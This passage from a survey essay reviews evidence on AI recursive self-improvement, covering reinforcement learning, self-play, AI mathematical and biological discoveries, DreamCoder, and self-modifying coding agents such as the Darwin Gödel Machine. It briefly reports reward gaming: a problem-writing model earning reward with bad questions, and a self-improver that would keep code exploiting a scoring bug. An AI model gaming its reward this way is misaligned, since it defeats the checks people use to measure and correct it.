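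Where the starting models often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing more answers. This accounted for all of the physics gain in a later version of ProRL. Where the starting models had enough tokens, the trained models mostly just solved the same problems more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. The main physics test was biased towards this result because it excluded problems that one particular untrained model never solved, but Yang also checked the result on 671 unfiltered problems.

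*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each within 64 attempts. The paper nevertheless concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests problems in which a familiar formula no longer applies. Training raised a model with 9 billion weights to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode off. But success depended heavily on how often a model was right before training. Another model, with 8 billion weights, learned all 10 of the physical mechanisms it had already got right more than 10% of the time, but only 6 of the 32 it had got right less than 0.5% of the time. Neither more training nor a different reward changed this limit.

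Researchers have also studied the networks' internals, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new abilities created by training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what a model outputs but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that the learned features stay largely the same throughout training. It also finds that a model can learn to solve hard problems it previously could not while forgetting how to solve some easy ones, so the total number of problems solved does not show the gain.

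Part of the dispute may come from treating reliability and ability as opposites. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 4% of the time. Becoming more reliable at steps it could already do has made it able to solve a problem that it couldn't solve before.

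In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) generalizes a similar idea and argues that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training makes them more likely. If it can do each step but can't combine them, composition is the limit. If it lacks some of the steps, it must learn them first. Qu's experiments use small models and artificial tasks, but the distinction would explain why careful researchers keep getting different results.

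On balance, reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes models more reliable, and sometimes adds abilities close to those they already had. Most of these experiments use open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at the leading laboratories, which publish little about those runs.

### Problems the model sets itself

In all of this work, people supply the problems. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, were designed to generate their own. In R-Zero, one copy of a language model, the Challenger, writes problems and another copy, the Solver, tries to answer them. Both copies are trained by reinforcement learning, and the Challenger gets the highest reward for problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. This suits the training method, because the Solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or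 all succeed. If the Solver's success rate is *p*, the variance of its rewards is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time and only about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time. Both systems still depend on human data, because they start from a model trained on human text.

Self-play of this kind works best when a program can check the answers. Absolute Zero can run code to check an answer, and other systems use proof checkers. R-Zero instead relies on how much the Solver's answers agree when it attempts the same question several times. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero's two copies did better than a single model playing both roles, but that their progress levelled off after a few rounds.

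Agreement among the Solver's answers is a weak signal. As the problems get harder, the Solver's most common answer is more likely to be wrong. Its answers also disagree when a question is ambiguous or makes no sense, so the Challenger can earn rewards by writing bad questions instead of hard ones. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites work that attributes the levelling off of long training runs to a problem generator that exploits its reward in this or a similar way. It also cites a finding that the rule for selecting training problems affects stability more than the design of the reward does. The paper argues that once a model has learned what it can from its own problems, further training amounts to the model copying itself.

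Self-set problems can also become repetitive without anyone noticing. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways this happens. If the system only requires variety within each batch, the Challenger can return to the same problems a few batches later. If the system measures variety by wording, the Challenger can write many differently worded problems that all require the same skill. PasoDoble, a related system, draws its problems from pre-training text, and according to *SPADE* it kept improving past the point where R-Zero stopped. This fits the experiments with teachers, since the text is another source of outside information.

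In Go, the opponent sets the difficulty and the rules determine what is correct, but a language model that writes its own problems has to set the difficulty and supply a standard of correctness itself. Chen, Wang and Qu rank such standards from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and other ways of running code, models trained to judge, and a model's own confidence. They observe that systems with more reliable standards improve themselves more, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

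### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul asked what a closed system would need in order to keep improving. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, he argues that such a system can master any capability if its feedback is informative enough and aligned with the intended goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. In practice, increasing capacity means using larger networks and more computing time.

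Each failure involves a different missing condition. When each model in a series trains on unfiltered text from the one before, it gets no feedback. R-Zero gets feedback from agreement among its answers, but agreement can become a less reliable sign of correctness as training continues. A model trained on mathematics problems with stored solutions gets accurate feedback, but it has almost no successful attempts to learn from on the problems it consistently fails.

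A particular training method may still fail even when the conditions are met. The survey describes work by Lin in which a model learned to program with a reward that depended only on whether its code worked. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, although the tasks and the standard had not changed. Schaul's argument concerns what a system could learn in principle, and does little to show whether today's algorithms would learn it.

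The condition on feedback is probably the hardest to meet for general capability. Schaul proposes that models could play many different language games with one another, which might supply both feedback and variety. Clear rules determine whether a model has won a game, but not whether getting better at that game will make it better at anything else, so something outside the game still has to determine which games are worth playing.

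## New discoveries by AI and whether they raise general ability

Mathematicians and biologists already have many problems they want solved, so a system working on them doesn't have to decide which problems matter. Since 2025, AI systems have solved some that no person had solved. Each solution supports the artefact claim, but it is harder to tell whether finding one solution made the system better at finding the next.

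### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of having a new and valuable idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas that people don't usually put together, as in a poetic image. The second is to explore a space of ideas whose rules stay fixed, as a composer does when writing another fugue. The third is to change the rules of the space, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other geometries. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

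The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized this in 2006. His model of a creative system has three sets of rules. *R* determines which ideas belong to the space, *T* how the system gets from existing ideas to new ones, and *E* how good an idea is. For the composer, *R* defines a fugue, *T* is a way of working and *E* is taste. Exploring means using *T* and *E* to search the space that *R* defines. Wiggins describes transforming as exploring a space of rule sets, which requires a way to change the rules and a standard for preferring one set to another. *T* can also change while *R* stays the same. A composer who learns to work backwards from the ending may write fugues they would never have reached before.

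Recursive creativity means using one's own creations to enlarge what one can create next. In these terms, a system is recursively creative if something it made becomes part of its own *R*, *T* or *E*, and it can then reach good ideas that it could not have reached before in the same time. A mathematician who proves a lemma and uses it in a harder proof meets this definition, even though the rules of proof haven't changed. A program that proves ten thousand theorems but never uses any of them again does not meet it.

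An AI system's discovery can feed back into the system in three ways. The system can keep the discovery and use it on later problems, as a mathematician does with a lemma. Engineers can use it as training data, changing the weights of the model or its successor. Or the discovery can be a better design for the system itself, such as a faster chip or a better training algorithm.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematics and its effect on training

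Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, produced new mathematics and changes to the computing that its own language model depends on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

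DeepMind's white paper, by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, reported tests on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The most famous result concerns multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers, or matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48, using complex numbers. Since the method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, one can apply it repeatedly to large matrices. The number of multiplications for an *n*×*n* matrix then grows as

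$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792} \quad \text{instead of} \quad n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.807}.$$

Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the formulas, so nobody disputes that it is correct. Its novelty needs some qualification, because Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. However, Waksman's method works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so it can't be used on blocks. Within weeks of the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. Other groups have reproduced the general approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and reports good results with openly available models.

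The white paper's other results were about Google's own computers. A new scheduling rule recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. The speedup came from a better rule for cutting a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip, not from the 48-multiplication method.

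The step from 23% to 1% shows how much a gain can shrink on its way into a whole system. If the routine takes up a share *s* of the training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,s.$$

A total saving of 1% implies that this routine's share of the total time, *s*, was about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much.

Speeding up a training run produces the same model slightly sooner, not a more intelligent one. Google could use the saved computing time for a run that is 1% larger, but the effect would be tiny. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 1% gain equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress, and doubling the compute available for training would take 70 such gains. Novikov and colleagues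 called the gains moderate and said that each round of the feedback loop takes months. They suggested training a later model to do unaided what the present one can do only with AlphaEvolve's search, which would raise its ability more directly.

People also did more of the work than the name AlphaEvolve suggests. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which hidden constraints and scoring rules would steer the system towards valid solutions. In Wiggins's terms, AlphaEvolve explored while people revised the constraints (*R*) and the scoring rules (*E*).

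### Erdős problems under controlled conditions

AlphaEvolve needs problems whose solutions a program can score, whereas most open problems in mathematics call for a general proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test in September of whether models can find such proofs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each of five models made one attempt at each problem without internet access or human help, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

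OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
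| 74 | Can a network that is extremely close to needing only two colours still need infinitely many? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Do the pairwise sums of *n* numbers always involve far more than log *n* different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 arise from forbidding some two-colourable pattern in a network? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

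Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number in a set of *n* positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is only 7. Before 2026, the best construction for large sets brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if *n* is large enough, but the proof doesn't show how large *n* must be.

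Lean leaves little doubt that these proofs are correct, but it doesn't check whether their ideas are new. An OpenAI manager once claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If so, they are examples of what Boden calls combining, which can still produce important mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

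Epoch used the same pre-release version of Astra throughout, and there is no sign that solving a problem improved it. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Astra failed on all 172 completed repeat attempts at 56 other problems. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Bloom thinks one new insight could settle all seven, though that would be surprising. Each attempt is separate, so the test can't show whether a model would use such an insight from one problem to solve another.

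### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. Astra had solved five of the 68 for more than $220,000. OpenAI's results aren't directly comparable with Astra's, because OpenAI didn't follow Epoch's protocol and, according to International Business Times, didn't publish its prompts.

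The manuscripts vary in reliability. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. The most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, were still unconfirmed when the first reports appeared.

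Some correct proofs may be of little use until somebody explains them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Such a proof settles a question, but people can't easily learn a method from it. An earlier AI proof was more useful. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques helped to solve other important problems within days. The result made the field of mathematics more capable, but it didn't necessarily improve the model.

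Training on the manuscripts would be easy, but the effect might be small. If each has 20,000 tokens, the 722 manuscripts total about 14 million, or one token in 700,000 of a ten-trillion-token training set. Epoch AI treats solutions in the training data as contamination, because a later model could reproduce an answer without being better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning could do more, but at $300 an attempt, a group of eight attempts at one hard problem costs $2,400. On most of Epoch's problems, every attempt would have failed and Astra would have learned nothing from them.

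OpenAI's model may have posed some of the problems itself, a less publicised possibility that bears more directly on recursive creativity. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suggested this to Scientific American because some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was doing some of the work that Epoch's benchmark leaves out. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it.

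### The enzyme system credited to Claude

In biology, a checker can't settle whether a finding is right, and it can be harder to establish who found it. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made a discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), around 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

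Human scientists at Anthropic did the laboratory work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate pieces of RNA. This suggests a working system, but nobody yet knows what it does. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery is the arrangement around it. Anthropic published the work without peer review. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" and said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

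A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude made the discovery on its own. He says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

Yoon and colleagues point to session records in which Claude examines the raw DNA and recognises the unusual repeats, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These are good evidence of how Claude noticed the pattern, but weaker evidence that nothing in its training had made it more likely to pick out this system. To settle that, outsiders would need to know whether the Copenhagen team's conversations ever reached the training data or the agents. If they did, the finding might not be historically new or,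 in any interesting sense, new to Claude.

A possible gene-editing tool doesn't help a language model to reason, even if Claude found it unaided. If the discovery helps to improve a later model, it will most likely do so as training data. Anthropic says that one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments, so the team's laboratory results could help to train a successor. That successor might be better at biology, but the preprint doesn't report a better model.

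### Solved problems as building blocks

The clearest case of recursive creativity is a much smaller one, DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021. It writes short programs to solve problems such as turning one list of numbers into another. It alternates between two phases. In the first, it searches for programs that fit the given examples, using a neural network to suggest which building blocks to try. In the second, it finds fragments that recur in its solutions and adds them to a library as new building blocks. It also trains the network on its past solutions and on problems it makes up by running random programs.

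A library of routines from earlier problems can make a new solution much easier to find. With 10 possible instructions, there are 10¹² programs of 12 instructions. Suppose earlier problems have left the solver with three routines of four instructions each, and the new solution consists of exactly those three. The solution is then one of only 13³, or 2,197, programs with three steps. But storing everything would be a mistake, because a thousand useless routines would raise the number of 12-step programs to more than 10³⁶.

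DreamCoder adds a code fragment to its library only if doing so shortens the library and the solutions combined. Storing a four-instruction routine and calling it five times takes 4 + 5 = 9 instructions, whereas writing it out each time takes 20. If the solver uses the routine only once, storing it makes the total longer.

In the experiments with lists, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that takes the largest number, the second largest and so on. The same program written in the original instructions has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a blind search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

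On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. Both the library and the network contributed to this gain, since the system generally solved fewer new problems when Ellis and colleagues removed either one. Across different kinds of problem, systems whose libraries had more layers of routines built from other routines also tended to solve more problems (a correlation of 0.79).

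In principle, DreamCoder could write the same programs without the library, since each routine stands for instructions it already had. In Wiggins's terms, DreamCoder changes *T* and not *R*. Changing *T* is enough for recursive creativity, because a program that takes 10⁷² years to find is out of reach in practice. But people chose the problems and the starting instructions, and the rule for adding to the library never changed. DreamCoder also became more capable only within each field, not in general, because it learned a separate library for each kind of problem. For example, the routines it learned for lists didn't help it draw pictures.

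Attempts to do the same with large language models have had mixed results. In 2025 Eric Pang built a program, inspired by DreamCoder, that saves promising solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles and shows the model the closest ones when it tries new puzzles. It scored 26% on the second version of the benchmark, where Grok 4, the model he used, scored 16% alone. However, the program also gives the model several tries at each puzzle, which helps even without saved solutions.

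In the same year, Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas while it proves theorems, actually reuses them. They found no case in which it directly reused a lemma it had learned. Its advantage over simply prompting the model also disappeared once they accounted for the extra computing it used. A language model may already have learned most of the lemmas worth storing, at least for school and competition mathematics.

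A library of proved results can help more in research mathematics. The disproof of the distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI, this is mainly because the proof relies on a deep result that Lean's standard library didn't contain, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles. Once such a result is in the library, any later proof by a person or a machine can use it in one line.

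Reuse also spreads mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the sign error in OpenAI's release invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended, so OpenAI had to withdraw all three. A system that builds on its own results has to check them before storing them, or one early error can undermine every later result that depends on it.

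## AI systems that improve AI systems

DreamCoder added to its library as it solved problems, but its rule for doing so never changed. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that can also rewrite parts of their own procedure. In most of these experiments, a language model edits the scaffold that supplies its instructions, tools and memory, while its weights stay the same. AI laboratories go further and use one model to help build the next. Their results are harder to interpret because many people and a great deal of computing power also contribute.

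### A program that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so they had it improve itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

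Here *I*_t is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by the quality of its solutions to a test task. The task was to find a hidden rule from labeled ten-bit strings. Each label showed whether a certain hidden subset of the string's bits had an odd or even number of 1s, but some labels were wrong.

The average score rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model. It fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. The original improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, so the weaker model did not start with a lower score. GPT-3.5 could use the improver but usually made it worse when rewriting it. This resembles the thresholds that Hall and von Neumann proposed, though one task and a few models can't show whether there is a sharp boundary.

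One of the improvers that GPT-4 had improved also did better than the original on five new tasks. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many logical constraints at once, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

The results depended on the scoring program as much as on the model. In an early version, some code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring program gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. An improver that selects for high scores will keep such code. Zelikman and colleagues did not claim full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

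### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself, but the new system relies on tests. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent that has two tools, and repeats four steps.

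1. A fixed program picks an agent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the agent's failures and proposes a change.
3. The agent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The fixed program tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

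where α is the share of problems it solves and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the problems and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% but has no offspring gets 0.047, so the program still picks it almost half as often. This helped, because the line leading to the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

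After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. In this benchmark, agents fix reported faults in real software, and hidden tests check the results. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

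Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with a component missing. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 problems.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The program always picks the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The program keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

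The third row, where the starting agent made all the changes, matters most for the recursion claim. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on the improver getting better. The other 11 points are some of the best evidence that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents. But the full run cost more than twice as much as the about $10,000 run with a fixed improver, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of a better improver.

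SWE-bench Verified has also lost credibility since then. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed that September. These faults affect the scores before and after self-modification, so they probably don't account for the whole rise. However, part of the rise might come from a better scaffold helping the model reproduce fixes it remembers.

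Tests on other problems and models are therefore more informative. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold that developed on Polyglot transferred less well. It more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model it developed with, but added only 1.2 or 1.3 points with two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot result suggests that some of them compensated for one model's weaknesses.

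### What later systems changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well, but a good programmer may not be good at producing better programmers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50% of problems but its descendants average 45%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. The second is the better one to develop further, even though the first is more useful now. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a system with access to the true value of this measure could, under certain assumptions, simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, one can only estimate it by producing and testing descendants.

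*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the same gap in another way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at the task also makes the system better at modifying itself, because both are coding. An agent that got better at translating poetry would not become better at editing its own program. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that modifies the agent in one program, and it can edit both.

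Other systems differ in when they make changes or how they choose among them. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can decide which changes to keep without testing them on tasks. The agents inspect different modifications and combine compatible ones. Skipping the tests could save money, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. But the model then judges its own work, which has often caused problems when models train on their own output.

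*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets stricter conditions for such experiments. One run must produce several improvements, because a single gain could be luck. Every agent must be tested with the same budget, and the gains must carry over to tasks not used in selection. The paper also compares the results with a strong agent that people developed. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets these standards fairly well, but some of its later agents made several attempts at each problem, so part of their gain may have come from using more computation.

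*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent limited to a fixed set of possible changes eventually stops getting much better at its task. For its improvement to keep accelerating, new kinds of change would have to keep becoming available. The paper finds that current coding agents do level off, but so did human programmers before they had AI tools, so this does not show that a fixed set of changes is the cause. The idea still helps in comparing these experiments with what laboratories do. An agent that edits only its scaffold can write itself new tools, but its model's weights limit how well it can invent and use them, whereas a laboratory can replace the model.

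### Research by AI agents

Improving a model also takes research, which is harder to score than a coding problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and these researchers may favour their own approach, but they also knew the questions unusually well.

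*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laboratories' own tests, which show a similar split. Recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. In an optimisation problem, the agent can see at once from a score whether a change helped. To debug a failed training run, it has to work out what went wrong, often from incomplete evidence.

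It is less clear whether models lack good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which human researchers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite a 2026 account of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Ratings of ideas may be a poor guide to research ability, because an idea can sound promising and still fail when tested.

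### What the laboratories report about themselves

The most direct evidence about AI helping to build its successors comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures research progress. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time, making it instantaneous would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6).

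Estimates of the overall effect on productivity are smaller and mostly subjective. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers reported a gain of about 4 times from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. People can misjudge such effects, and a 2025 experiment found that AI tools made engineers less productive.

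Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

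AI does a growing share of research work, but the rate of progress has not yet changed as clearly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam argued that month that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. Both claims are compatible with a large change in who does the work. A laboratory that gives a quarter of its projects to a model may have moved its researchers to projects that limit progress more, or started projects that were not worth a researcher's time.

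### Whether the next improvement takes less work

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a stricter test than whether each system is better than the last. A successor shows *recursive gain* if its predecessor helped to produce it and it can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. "Comparable" means relative to the system making the improvement. If *w*_t is the least work that system *t* needs for an improvement of a given size, the main condition is

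$$w_{t+1} < w_t.$$

Suppose system A uses 100 hours of computing to produce B, which is 10% better. There is recursive gain if B needs 80 hours to produce a system 10% better than itself, but not if it needs 120, even though each system is still better than its maker. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a series in which such gains continue from each system to the next.

Sunehag's test is more demanding than Good's argument or the successor claim. It even excludes Chalmers's steady 10% gains if every generation takes the same amount of work. Those gains would still compound exponentially, so failing the test doesn't mean that progress will stop. The work needed for an improvement of fixed size also can't keep falling forever. If the first improvement takes 100 steps of computation, the work can fall at most 99 times, by at least one step each time. After that, recursive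 gain requires larger improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets part of the test. Replacing the evolving improver with the starting agent changed the results, so the improver contributed to its successors. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change, so the full system wasted fewer attempts. But these figures cover a whole run, so they don't directly test for recursive gain. A direct test would give an early agent and a late agent the same budget and compare how much each could improve itself. The late agent might do worse even if it were the better improver, because the early agent still has the easy improvements available.

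Another complication in AI laboratories is that AI can reduce human work while increasing machine work. Sunehag suggests counting the two separately. For example, a laboratory might be able to do 100 hours of human work and 1,000 units of machine work a day, with both happening at the same time.

| | Human work | Machine work | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 5,000 hours | 10,000 units | 50 days |
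| Next comparable improvement | 2,000 hours | 40,000 units | 40 days |

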